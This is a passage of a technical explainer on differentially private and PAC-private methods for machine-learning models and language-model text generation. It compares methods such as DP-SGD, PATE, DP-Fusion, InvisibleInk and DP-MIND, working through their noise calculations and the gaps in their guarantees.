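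The attacks can also look stronger in tests than they would be in practice. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that LiRA became much weaker when developers used standard methods against overfitting, and weaker still when they started from a pretrained model. These measures preserved or improved the models' accuracy. The records that LiRA scored as most likely to be training data also varied considerably between training runs.

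Jebreel and colleagues also point out that most tests use equal numbers of members and non-members, although members are usually rare. If half the candidates are members, an attack with a true-positive rate of 4% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% is right in 98% of the cases where it answers "present". If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, it is right in 29%. This is a good reason to doubt a single "present" answer from such an attack, but it is less reassuring for the most exposed person. If the true-positive rate for that person were 99.9%, a "present" answer would still be right 91% of the time, with the same false-positive rate and one member in a hundred.

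A newer approach adds an unproven defence to a proven one. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) added a filter to DP-SGD that removes unusual-looking records during training. When deciding whether to remove a record, the filter can use other people's records only through the privately trained model. This restriction let them prove that two neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering, so the filter doesn't raise the proven ε.

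In audits where the attacker could plant a record (a canary) and see the finished model, the lower bound on ε fell to about zero in many cases, with little loss of accuracy. It also fell when Modi and colleagues designed canaries to get past the filter. They acknowledge that the filter may remove genuine records from small minority groups. They also say that either the true leakage is lower than the theory predicts or current audits have a blind spot. If a later attack gets past the filter, the original ε still limits how much the attack can reveal.

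## Adding noise to a trained model

The proof that added noise gives a model a particular ε requires the model's sensitivity, which is the largest difference between its outputs over all pairs of neighbouring inputs. Training with a penalty can make those outputs very similar, so that little noise is needed to hide the difference. But if a developer measures the largest remaining difference only on test pairs and adds just enough noise to hide it, the proof does not hold, because an untested pair may differ more.

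### Noise matched to the test pairs

Suppose a program turns each customer's message into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends it to the merchant. The program scales down any vector longer than 1. The developer wants ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. By the usual rule for normal noise, the standard deviation must be

√(2 · ln(1.25/δ)) / ε ≈ 9.69

times the sensitivity. After training, the two vectors in a test pair are never more than 0.05 apart, so the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 9.69 × 0.05, or 0.48, to every number in the vector.

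Then a customer writes a message unlike any in the tests, and its vector points in the opposite direction from its neighbour's. The two vectors are 2 apart, the largest distance that the length limit allows. An observer who knows both has a distinguishing advantage of

2Φ(d/2σ) − 1,

where d is the distance, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Here the advantage is 0.96, so the observer names the right message 98% of the time. At the same δ, this pair has an ε of about 25.

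The developer could instead set the noise for the enforced limit of 2, which gives a standard deviation of 19.4.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Advantage on a pair 0.05 apart | Advantage on a pair 2 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 19.4 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

With the larger noise, the guarantee no longer depends on the tests.

However, this much noise hides the request along with the debt, because any two messages have vectors at most 2 apart, including a request for gloves and a request for a ladder. Protecting secrets in training data takes less noise because many people contribute to one output. If a hospital publishes the average of 10,000 patients' vectors, replacing one patient moves the average by at most 0.0002, so noise of 0.0019 is enough.

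### Limits built into the network

A developer can also build the limit into the network. A layer is *K-Lipschitz* if moving its input by a distance t never moves its output by more than K·t. The developer can enforce this by dividing the layer's weights by the largest factor by which they stretch any input, then multiplying by K.

In *NeuralDP*, Knolle, Makowski and colleagues (2021) put one such layer inside a network and add normal noise to its output. They reject training penalties because penalties cannot provably enforce the limit. On handwritten digits, with a stated ε of 1, their network reached 98.6% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for DP-SGD and 99.1% without privacy. On chest X-rays of children, with a stated ε of 6, it reached 89.9%, compared with 82.5% for DP-SGD on the same pretrained network.

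The argument for these ε values has two gaps. First, the sensitivity of a K-Lipschitz layer is K times the largest distance between two inputs, but Knolle and colleagues set the noise from K alone and state no limit on the inputs. Two 28-by-28-pixel digit images with pixel values from 0 to 1 can be 28 apart. Second, the post-processing argument covers only calculations that use only the noisy output. During training, the gradients that update the noisy layer and the layers before it depend on the original images, and the labels enter the calculation after the noise. The published weights may therefore reveal more about a training record than the stated ε allows.

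The design works when the secret is in the input to a trained model and the observer sees only what comes after the noise. If inputs are clipped to length 1 and K = 1, the layer's outputs for any two inputs differ by at most 2, as in the vector example.

Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023), in *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, use Lipschitz layers to protect training records. DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient because ordinary networks have no known limit on its length. In their networks, the architecture sets that limit. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input and an error signal that travels back from the output, so its length is at most the product of their lengths. Suppose the software clips inputs to length 1, no layer lengthens the signals passing through it in either direction, and the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the output. Both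 lengths are then at most 1 in every layer. In a network with four such layers and no other weights, the length of the whole gradient is at most √4, or 2, and the developer can set the noise for that value. After each step, the software moves the weights back within their limits, which is post-processing.

Ten layers with K = 2 could stretch the signal by a factor of 1,024, and the noise would have to grow by the same factor. With K = 0.5, almost no signal would get through.

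The main benefit is speed, since the software doesn't have to compute a separate gradient for every record. In a comparison on nine tabular datasets, DP-SGD ranked cases more accurately on six and the new method on two, with one tie. Béthune and colleagues calculate ε with a common shortcut, assuming that each record enters a batch independently at random, although their software shuffles the data. They also leave out the privacy lost by trying many settings on the same data. A developer would have to deal with both problems before quoting the ε to a customer.

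### Checking the actual dataset in private

The worst-case dataset is sometimes very different from the actual one. Suppose a company with 10,001 employees publishes its median salary. Salaries run from 10,000 to 110,000 in steps of 10, and the software clips them to between 0 and 200,000. On some payrolls, replacing one salary can move the median from 0 to 200,000, so the sensitivity is 200,000. On the actual payroll, one replacement moves the median by at most 10, which is the *local sensitivity*.

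Setting the noise by the local sensitivity would leak information. Suppose the three middle salaries on another payroll are all 60,000 and the next one up is 110,000. No single replacement moves the median, so the local sensitivity is 0 and the company publishes exactly 60,000. If one of the three middle earners had a salary of 150,000 instead, the median would be the same, but replacing one more salary could raise it to 110,000, so the local sensitivity would be 50,000 and the company would add a lot of noise. Anyone who sees exactly 60,000 can therefore rule out the payroll with the 150,000 salary.

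*Smooth sensitivity*, which Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith introduced in 2007, solves this problem by also considering payrolls further away. Let A(k) be the largest local sensitivity that changing k salaries could produce. The smooth sensitivity is the largest value of

A(k) · e^(−βk)

over all k, where β is a small number that depends on ε and δ. This value changes by a factor of at most e^β between neighbours, so the amount of noise reveals very little. For the payroll with steps of 10, A(k) is 10(k + 1). With β = 0.02, the product peaks at about 188. Laplace noise with a scale of 2 × 188/0.5, or about 750, then gives ε = 0.5 with δ = 0.00001. Noise based on the ordinary sensitivity would need a scale of 400,000.

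*Propose-test-release* makes the check itself private. Before looking at the data, the company proposes a limit on the local sensitivity, say 600. The software then counts how many salaries would have to change for the local sensitivity to exceed 600. In this example, the count is 60. Neighbouring payrolls have counts that differ by at most 1, so adding Laplace noise of scale 4 makes the count private with ε = 0.25. If the noisy count is above 46, the software publishes the median with Laplace noise of scale 600/0.25 = 2,400, which uses another 0.25 of ε. Otherwise it publishes nothing. A payroll that already breaks the limit has a count of 0 and passes the test about once in 200,000 times, and δ accounts for that chance.

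Both methods give ordinary differential privacy for every neighbouring pair of datasets, but they require an exact calculation or a proven bound that covers all datasets within many changes of the real one. For a median salary, a sorted list of the salaries is enough to calculate this. Nobody knows how to calculate how far a neural network's weights could move if any 60 training records changed, and trying a sample of such changes would not give the count that the test needs.

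### Combining separately trained models

Another approach limits each record's influence by using it to train only one model. In PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), the developer splits the private data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. Each teacher's prediction on a question counts as one vote. The software adds noise to the vote counts and publishes only the answer with the highest noisy count.

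Suppose a hospital splits its 10,000 patients among 250 teacher models, which vote yes or no on a diagnosis. Replacing one patient can change at most one vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of 2/ε to each count is enough to make the answer ε-differentially private, however the teachers behave. With ε = 0.1, the scale is 20. The noise then reverses a vote of 200 to 50 about once in 800 times, and a vote of 130 to 120 about 38% of the time. Better training can make the teachers agree more often, which makes the answers more accurate without changing the privacy proof.

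Each answer from the teachers uses up some of the privacy budget, so developers usually have the teachers label a limited set of public examples and then train a "student" model on them. Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, so the student's later answers use up no more of the budget. The SELENA defence also trained a student on teachers' predictions, but its teachers were trained on overlapping data and it added no noise, and the student leaked information about the training data.

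PATE needs a lot of data. Each teacher in the example learns from only 40 patients, and Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Differentially Private Neural Network Training Under the Hidden State Assumption* that weak teachers make the method rely heavily on public data. In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) tested PATE as a service that answers questions directly. With the total privacy loss fixed at ε = 1, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing on all six of their datasets as the number of questions grew. Under some analyses of PATE, the privacy loss is smaller when the teachers agree, but the resulting ε depends on the private votes, so a developer can't easily tell in advance how many questions the system can answer, and publishing the exact ε could leak information.

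Chen and colleagues combine weights instead of votes. In each round, several models start from the same public weights and train without noise on separate data. The method limits the length of each model's contribution to at most C, averages the contributions of the K models, and adds normally distributed noise. Changing one model's contribution moves the average by at most 2C/K. Chen and colleagues prove that the privacy loss levels off instead of growing with every round, but only if the attacker sees just the final model and no earlier versions. They report better accuracy than DP-SGD and PATE on standard image collections.

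### Sampling the sensitivity

A developer who can neither calculate nor enforce a useful limit can still set the noise from measurements, provided that the privacy claim is weaker. Rubinstein and Aldà (2017), in *Pain-Free Random Differential Privacy with Sensitivity Sampling*, give a procedure for any computation, even one whose code nobody has analysed:

1. Choose a distribution P and draw enough records from it for one dataset, plus a spare.
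2. Run the computation on the dataset, replace the last record with the spare, and run it again.
3. Record the distance between the two results, and repeat the whole process many times.
4. Sort the distances, take one near the top of the list, and use it as the sensitivity in an ordinary noise rule.

The result is random differential privacy, in which the inequality may fail for a share γ of randomly drawn pairs. In the simplest case, the developer uses the largest of 999 sampled distances. A new pair's distance exceeds it with probability at most one in 1,000, because each of the 1,000 distances is equally likely to be the largest. So γ is 0.1%, a probability taken over the random draw of both the sample and the new pair.

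Rubinstein and Aldà use the example of a bank that publishes the average time its customers take to default on a loan. The times have no upper limit, so the sensitivity is unbounded. Suppose the bank has 1,000 customers whose times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five years. Replacing one customer then moves the average by more than 0.035 years only once in 1,000 times. If the bank sets its noise for a sensitivity of 0.035 years, γ is 0.1%. Customers lose protection when their times differ from their replacements' by more than about 35 years.

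The guarantee is also sensitive to the choice of P. If the real records come from another distribution Q, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is at most τ per record, Rubinstein and Aldà prove that γ grows by at most

√((n + 1) · τ / 2)

for a dataset of n records. Suppose each record is one yes-or-no answer, and 50.7% of real patients would say yes instead of the assumed 50%. Then τ is about 0.0001, and for 10,000 patients the bound on γ rises from 0.1% to about 71%. The true failure rate may be much lower, but the theorem no longer shows that.

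The developer must also draw the samples without using the private dataset. If the computation trains a model, measuring 999 distances takes 1,998 training runs. In the vector example, noise of 0.48 could support such a claim if the developer drew the test pairs at random from a stated population of customers, but the claim would give no guarantee for the pair that is 2 apart.

### PAC privacy

Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, also set noise by simulation, but their guarantee, probably approximately correct (PAC) privacy, limits how often an attacker's guess about the data is right, averaged over the possible datasets and outputs. The developer specifies the distribution the data come from and what counts as a correct guess. The attacker knows both of these and the procedure, sees the output and has unlimited computing power.

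The ceiling depends on *mutual information*, a measure of how much the output tells an observer about the data on average. If it is at most B, no attacker's success rate can rise by more than √(B/2) above the best guess without the output. This holds for every kind of guess. To keep the mutual information of a single number below B, it is enough to add normal noise with a standard deviation of

s / √(2B),

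where s is the standard deviation of the number across possible datasets.

Suppose a hospital picks a random half of a pool of 10,000 people and publishes their average age, which varies by 0.2 years from one random half to another. PAC privacy with B = 0.01 requires noise of 1.4 years, and nobody can then correctly guess whether a given person is in the chosen half more than about 57% of the time. A Laplace mechanism could guarantee the same limit with noise of only 0.1 years, because one person aged between 0 and 100 can move the average by at most 0.02. PAC privacy needs more noise here partly because its limit covers guesses about the whole dataset. It has the advantage when a procedure is too complicated for anyone to work out its sensitivity.

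Xiao and Devadas added noise to a small neural network trained on a random half of 70,000 handwritten digits. Keeping the mutual information below 1 reduced its accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%. But that limit doesn't protect a yes-or-no secret such as membership, since a mutual information of only ln 2, or 0.69, is enough to reveal the answer with certainty. It does limit harder guesses, so an attacker choosing among 100 equally likely values would succeed at most 36% of the time. Limiting an attacker's success at guessing membership to 52% would take about 32 times as much noise.

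Simulations can miss rare, extreme outputs, so the proof has to assume a known limit on output size. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) explains that the proof also holds only with a chosen level of confidence. One of the original procedures needs about 240,000 simulations for outputs of length at most 1, with 95% confidence and a safety margin of 0.01 in the average squared distance. Xiao and Devadas acknowledge that the method doesn't apply when nobody can simulate the source of the data. This is a serious obstacle for a shopping agent because its developer has no reliable distribution of customers' secrets.

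### Answering many questions under PAC privacy

Earlier answers help an attacker choose later questions. Suppose there are 128 equally likely training sets, and only one of them would change an answer by 1. The answer then has a standard deviation of 0.09. If earlier answers have narrowed the possibilities to that set and one other, the standard deviation rises to 0.5, and the noise must be nearly six times larger. Noise based on the original distribution protects only against someone who has seen no earlier answers, a point that *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) also makes about text generation.

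Zhu and colleagues solve this by having the server track what an ideal attacker would believe after each answer and set the next noise accordingly. They prove that the mutual information then grows only in proportion to the number of questions, even if an attacker chooses them. In their system, each person is in exactly 64 of 128 possible training sets, and the server picks one set at random and keeps using it. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) likewise keeps one sample across database queries, so an attacker starts with a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether someone is in it.

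The table shows the system's accuracy with a budget of 2^−32 per question, which limits the success rate of membership guesses to 51.08% after a million questions.

| Dataset | Ordinary model, all data | Half the data, no noise | PAC-private answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | 97.4% | 95.8% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 84.0% | 77.8% | 56.1% |
| IMDb (film reviews, 2 classes) | 87.1% | 85.1% | 69.1% |

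For comparison, the best result Zhu and colleagues cite for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 without extra data is 72.3% accuracy at ε = 1. They also used 210,000 private answers to label public images and discarded the uncertain labels. The student model they trained on the rest was 91.9% accurate, with the accuracy of membership guesses capped at 50.49%.

Accuracy hardly changes between a budget of 2^−16 and one of 2^−32. When all 128 models give the same label, the answer reveals nothing about which training set the server chose, so the server adds no noise. At the smallest budget, if even one model gives a different label, the server adds noise thousands of times larger than the difference between two labels. The server therefore returns the label if the models all agree, and otherwise picks almost at random among the labels they gave. Training the models to agree more often directly reduces the noise.

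Zhu and colleagues compare the 51.08% ceiling to differential privacy with ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.00001, but the two match only in their ceilings on membership guesses. They acknowledge that differential privacy is the stronger guarantee. A limit on average success still allows rare but severe leaks. Under the total budget for a million questions, a system could state outright whether a person was in the training set about once in 3,000 times, whereas δ = 0.00001 allows this at most once in 100,000.

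The theorem also treats the pool of people as public and hides only which half the server uses. Suppose the hospital's pool is its list of patients, and an outsider wants to know whether a woman was ever treated there. If her record has an unusual label that models memorise, the 64 models trained on it give that label and the other 64 give the usual one, so the server answers questions about her almost at random. If she were not in the pool, all the models would agree and the server would always give the usual label. Asking a few slightly different versions of the question would therefore reveal whether she was a patient. To hide who its patients are, the hospital would need a differential privacy guarantee for the whole system.

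Outside knowledge can also defeat the protection. There are only 128 possible training sets, so an attacker who has the list of sets and knows whether each of ten people was included can usually tell which set the server uses, and therefore who else is in it, without querying the server. Differential privacy limits how much the output can add to an attacker's knowledge of one person, even if the attacker already knows every other record.

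### What training contributes

Training a network with the noise in place can reduce the damage the noise does, because the network can learn to spread information over many numbers so that later layers can recover it. This doesn't change the privacy guarantee, which still comes from the enforced limit and the amount of noise.

Training can also make a smaller limit workable. In the vector example, the developer could calculate one vector from the request alone and a second, the correction, from the whole message. The program clips the correction to a length of 0.025, adds the two vectors and then adds the noise. Neighbouring messages contain the same request, so their first vectors are identical and the totals before noise can differ by at most 0.05. Noise of 0.48 now gives ε = 0.5 with δ = 0.00001 for every neighbouring pair, including messages unlike any in the tests. Two different requests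 can still have vectors nearly 2 apart, so the merchant can tell a request for gloves from a request for a ladder with an advantage of about 0.96.

A penalty on large corrections would help the model work with small ones, so that clipping reduces accuracy only slightly. If the corrections stay large despite training, the program clips more and the merchant gets a less useful vector, but the privacy bound stays the same. The design requires someone to separate the request from the private facts before the program calculates the first vector. If the debt affects how the software writes down the request, the debt can leak through that vector, and the noise is too small to hide it.

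## Limiting what a language model's output reveals about its input

The method of splitting a vector into a small correction and a part that depends only on the request also works for text. A language model can predict the next word once without the private facts and once with them, and software around the model can limit how far the second prediction moves the result from the first. The weights do not change, so nobody has to prove anything about the network.

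### Blending two predictions

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FUSION*, built such a mechanism for documents that contain personal details. The owner first tags the sensitive tokens, by hand or with software, and sorts them into groups such as names, dates and places. The model then rewrites the document one token at a time, and the software repeats four steps for each token:

1. Run the model on a public version of the document, in which placeholders replace all the tagged tokens, and record the probability of every possible next token.
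2. For each group, run the model on the same version with only that group's tokens restored.
3. Blend each of these private predictions with the public one. Give the private prediction the largest weight that keeps the Rényi divergence between the blend and the public prediction below a fixed limit, in both directions.
4. Average the blends over all the groups, draw the next token from this average, and add it to the text.

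The divergence never falls as the weight rises, so the software can find the largest permitted weight by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

Suppose the shopping agent is choosing between the words "cheap" and "nice". It would write "cheap" with 20% probability without the private facts, and with 70% probability after reading about the debt. If the debt is the only group and the divergence limit is 0.01, the private prediction gets a weight of 8%, and the probability of "cheap" rises to 24%. With a limit of 0.1, the probability rises to 33%. The limit holds no matter how strongly the debt influences the model.

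Here, two versions of a document are neighbours if one contains all the tokens of a single group and the other has placeholders for them. The software uses one placeholder for each missing token, so both versions have the same length, and the public version shows how long each secret is. An illness whose name is one token long leaves a different public version from one whose name is five tokens long, and the proof does not cover that difference.

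With m groups, generating each token takes m + 1 runs of the model. Eight groups need nine runs, but these can be done in parallel, so the user waits about as long as for one. A simpler version treats all tagged tokens as one group and needs only two runs.

### What the reported ε means

The divergences of successive tokens add up, and Thareja and colleagues convert the total into ε with a standard formula. They use Rényi divergence of order 2, for which the conversion adds ln(1/δ), or 6.9 at their δ of 0.001. Even a model that never received the secret would therefore get an ε of 6.9. A δ of 0.001 is also large, since it would allow a system to publish one document in a thousand unchanged.

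Their formula for ε includes the 6.9. With eight groups and 900 tokens, it gives ε = 9.2 for a divergence limit of 0.01 and ε = 31.5 for a limit of 0.1. They report a range of 16 to 66, close to what the formula gives with δ = 0.00001 and twice the divergence per token. By either calculation, ε is too large to rule out most attacks.

The total divergence is more informative before the conversion. If it is at most X, then

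true-positive rate ≤ √(e^X × false-positive rate).

With a limit of 0.01 per token, X is 2.3 for 900 tokens. An attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate can then detect a group's presence at most 31% of the time. With a limit of 0.1, X is 24.6 and the formula sets no cap on this attacker's detection rate.

### How useful the blended text is

Thareja and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, rewrite 100 cases from the European Court of Human Rights in which people had marked the personal details by hand. The attacker knew everything in a document except one group of details and had to pick that group from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. When the model rewrote the full document with an instruction to protect privacy, the strongest attack succeeded 63% of the time.

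A second test measured usefulness by having a model answer multiple-choice questions about 200-token passages after seeing only the rewritten versions. The table gives the results for the single-group version of DP-Fusion. The last column gives the formula's value for 200 tokens of output.

| Text the model rewrote | Correct answers | Success of the strongest attack | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted passage | 34% | 28% | 0 |
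| DP-Fusion, limit 0.01 | 37% | 26% | 11 |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.1 | 38% | 29% | 47 |
| DP-Fusion, limit 5 | 60% | 46% | 2,007 |
| DP-Fusion, limit 10 | 85% | 56% | 4,007 |
| Full passage | 98% | 63% | No limit |

At the small limits, DP-Fusion was hardly more useful than redaction, which takes one run per token and reveals nothing about the tagged tokens except their number and position. DP-Fusion became clearly more useful only at limits where the proven ε is meaningless.

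The larger limits looked better on 181 medical case reports, in which more than half of the text was private. With a limit of 10, the rewritten reports resembled the originals almost as closely as unprotected rewrites did, and attacks succeeded 17% of the time on average, compared with 69% for unprotected rewrites. But the same attacks succeeded only 12% of the time on redacted reports, which is worse than guessing, so the attacks may be a poor measure of leakage.

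Training could make the small limits more useful, as with the clipped corrections to a vector. If a penalty such as TWAIN's had already brought the difference between an agent's predictions with and without the private facts under the limit, the software would leave the predictions unchanged.

### Clipping the logits

A developer doesn't need to tag anything if the limit covers the whole text. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) describes DP-Prompt, a method that counts any two documents as neighbours. A language model paraphrases a document while the software clips every logit to a fixed range and samples from the whole vocabulary.

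A token's clipped logit can differ between the two documents by at most the width of the clipping range, whatever the documents contain, so that width can serve as Δ in the formula 2Δ/T. With a width of 1 and a temperature of 1, ε is at most 2 per token and, under basic composition, at most 200 for 100 tokens.

Even this weak guarantee ruins the text. With a range of width 1, the most likely token is at most 2.7 times as likely as the least likely. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, no token can then have a probability above about 0.005%, so the model picks tokens almost at random. When Thareja and colleagues tried DP-Prompt with a width of 5, the output was gibberish. With a width of 50 and a temperature of 0.75, it was readable, but ε was 120,000 for 900 tokens and the strongest attack succeeded 57% of the time.

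Utpala and colleagues ran their main experiments on ChatGPT, which doesn't expose its logits, so they couldn't clip them. They argue that the guarantee still holds because logits are always bounded in practice, but nobody can calculate ε without knowing the bound. They also acknowledge that sending private documents to ChatGPT's provider defeats the purpose of a method meant to work without a trusted party.

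Utpala and colleagues tested the paraphrases by trying to identify which of ten people had written a film review. The paraphrases preserved whether a review was positive or negative. An attacker trained on the original reviews did 54% worse on the paraphrases than on the originals, but one trained on paraphrases did only 10% worse. They warn that a paraphrase can also repeat explicit information, such as a postcode or bank details.

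### Clipping only what the secret adds

InvisibleInk, by Vinod and colleagues, writes new text based on several private documents, for example artificial medical notes based on real ones. Much of each logit depends on grammar and general knowledge, which the model has without seeing any private document. The software therefore runs the model once without the documents to get public logits, and once with each document to get private logits. It clips only the differences between the private and public logits, limiting them to between −C and C. In one example, these differences varied about a tenth as much as the logits. Clipping with C = 1 left more than 95% of the differences unchanged, while clipping the full logits with as little distortion would require a C of about 8.

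The software then averages the clipped differences over the B private documents and adds the average to the public logits. Replacing one document with a blank changes the result by at most C/B. For n tokens at temperature T, the total privacy loss is

ρ = n · C² / (2 · B² · T²),

and this gives an ε of at most ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)). Take 100 tokens with C = 1, T = 1 and δ = 0.000001. A single document then has an ε of about 103, roughly half the result of basic composition. Averaging over eight documents reduces ε to 7.4.

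Vinod and colleagues also found a safe way to sample from a short list of likely tokens. They choose the list from the public logits alone, so it can't depend on a secret. The list is about ten tokens longer than usual, so that it includes every token that any one private document could lift into the top k.

At ε = 10, InvisibleInk needed 8 to 16 model runs per token to write medical notes, while an earlier method needed 64 to 128 for notes of about the same quality. InvisibleInk's notes scored 71% to 74% on a measure of similarity to real ones. However, the model scored 68.6% without using any private notes, so the private data raised the score by only a few points.

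The reduction in ε comes largely from averaging, which doesn't help a shopping agent that has only one customer's message. To keep ε at 10 for a message of 100 tokens, the agent's developer would have to set C to about 0.16. The guarantee also covers each document separately, so a patient with several notes in the collection would have less protection.

### Adding noise to the text itself

DP-Fusion and InvisibleInk require the customer to trust whoever runs the model, because the software has to read the private text. A customer who doesn't trust the provider can disguise the text before sending it. *DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about very long documents. The customer's computer converts each token to its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in a language model. It adds random noise to the embedding and replaces the token with the one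 whose embedding is closest to the result.

The guarantee is a variant of differential privacy in which the limit depends on the distance d between two inputs:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The proof works like the one for the Laplace mechanism, with a noise density proportional to e^(−ε‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the length of the noise z. Picking the closest token is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

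Inputs that are far apart get little protection. At ε = 6, swapping a token for one at a distance of 0.1 changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.8. At a distance of 1 the limit is 403, and at a distance of 2 it is about 163,000. If several tokens differ, their distances add up. An observer may therefore find it hard to tell anxiety from depression but easy to tell either from a gambling debt. These limits also depend on the scale of the embeddings, so an ε of 6 here isn't comparable with an ε of 6 in ordinary differential privacy, or with a distance-based ε for a model with a different scale.

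### Training on noisy text

The provider's model receives the noisy document in chunks of about 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, it updates a short written memory of what matters for the customer's question. Liu and colleagues trained a model for this task by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for correct answers, and also for memories that resembled those a model had written from the clean text.

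This training can't weaken the guarantee, because everything the model does with the noisy document is post-processing. The bound would hold even if the training had failed, or if someone had trained the model to reconstruct the original. TWAIN also uses reinforcement learning, but its privacy depends on how well the training works. The guarantee doesn't cover the documents used for training, because the rewards require clean text. A developer who trained on customers' documents would need another mechanism, such as DP-SGD, to protect them.

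The table shows the accuracy of DP-MIND with a seven-billion-parameter model. The first three result columns cover questions that require combining facts from different parts of a document, and the last covers finding a short hidden passage.

| ε per unit of distance | Questions, 7,000 tokens | Questions, 112,000 tokens | Questions, 1.8 million tokens | Hidden passage, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
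| 6 | 56% | 45% | 39% | 5% |
| 7 | 76% | 69% | 59% | 42% |
| 8 | 80% | 73% | 63% | 82% |

Training on noisy text contributed little to these results. At ε = 7, an existing model trained without noise to keep such a memory answered 73% of the questions about the shortest documents and 56% of those about the longest. Training with noise raised these figures to 75% and 58%.

A last step, which restores the original words in the answer, raised them to 76% and 59%. The customer's computer does this using a record of which tokens it replaced. The guarantee doesn't cover the restored answer, because this step uses the clean text. That is harmless if only the customer reads the answer, but an agent that passed it on to a merchant could reveal the secret. The guarantee also doesn't cover the question, which the provider receives unchanged, so a customer who asks "Can I afford this with my debts?"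 tells the provider about the debts.

*Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) protects the question as well, by hiding it among invented ones. The customer's computer adds noise to the first part of the question and has a small model write several alternative endings. It then adds noise to all the endings, including the real one, and sends them in random order. The invented endings must be believable, because a provider who recognises them as fake can discard them.

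### Secrets outside the tags

A guarantee for tagged tokens doesn't protect a secret that the tagger missed. Thareja and colleagues tested three standard taggers on the court cases, which missed 4%, 14% and 19% of the people's names. The best tagger did worse on other details, such as reference numbers. When this tagger replaced the human annotators, the average success rate of attacks on redacted documents rose from 28% to 51%. Against DP-Fusion with a limit of 0.01, the rate rose from 27% to 38%. A developer can set the tagger to mark more tokens than necessary, which reduces the number of missed secrets but makes the rewritten text less useful.

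Even perfect tagging leaves clues in the surrounding text. A customer's software might tag the word "debt" but keep a sentence about bailiffs at the door. In the court cases, attacks on redacted documents did better than guessing even when people had done the tagging, probably because the remaining text made some candidates more likely. One rewritten case omitted the applicant's name and nationality but still described a new crime called "limited company stripping" in Denmark, which would help an observer find the case.

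The proof for DP-Fusion also assumes that one group of details reveals nothing about another. If a document names a patient and the clinic that treated her, the clinic's name may reveal her illness even when DP-Fusion limits the influence of every word about the illness. Differentially private training has a similar gap when the same fact appears in other people's records, as *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) explains.

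### Repeated sessions and other channels

Long outputs and repeated sessions weaken all of these guarantees. If DP-Fusion rewrites the same document ten times, with a total divergence of 2.3 each time, the divergences add up to 23, which is too large to limit an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate. With DP-MIND, a customer can avoid this by saving the noisy document and sending the same copy every time. Sending ten copies with fresh noise would multiply ε by ten.

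The guarantees for generated text cover only the tokens drawn through the mechanism. If an agent's searches and clicks depend on the secret only through those tokens, the bound also covers them, by post-processing. But if another part of the agent reads the customer's original message to decide which products to open, those clicks can reveal the customer's debt. A merchant might also learn something from the timing, since a long message takes longer to process than a one-line request. Liu, Guo and colleagues mention that the provider's systems may also store prompts in logs or leak them indirectly.

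A developer can close some of these gaps with ordinary engineering. They can give the rest of the agent only the protected text, and they can send every reply after the same fixed delay, if it is long enough for the slowest message.
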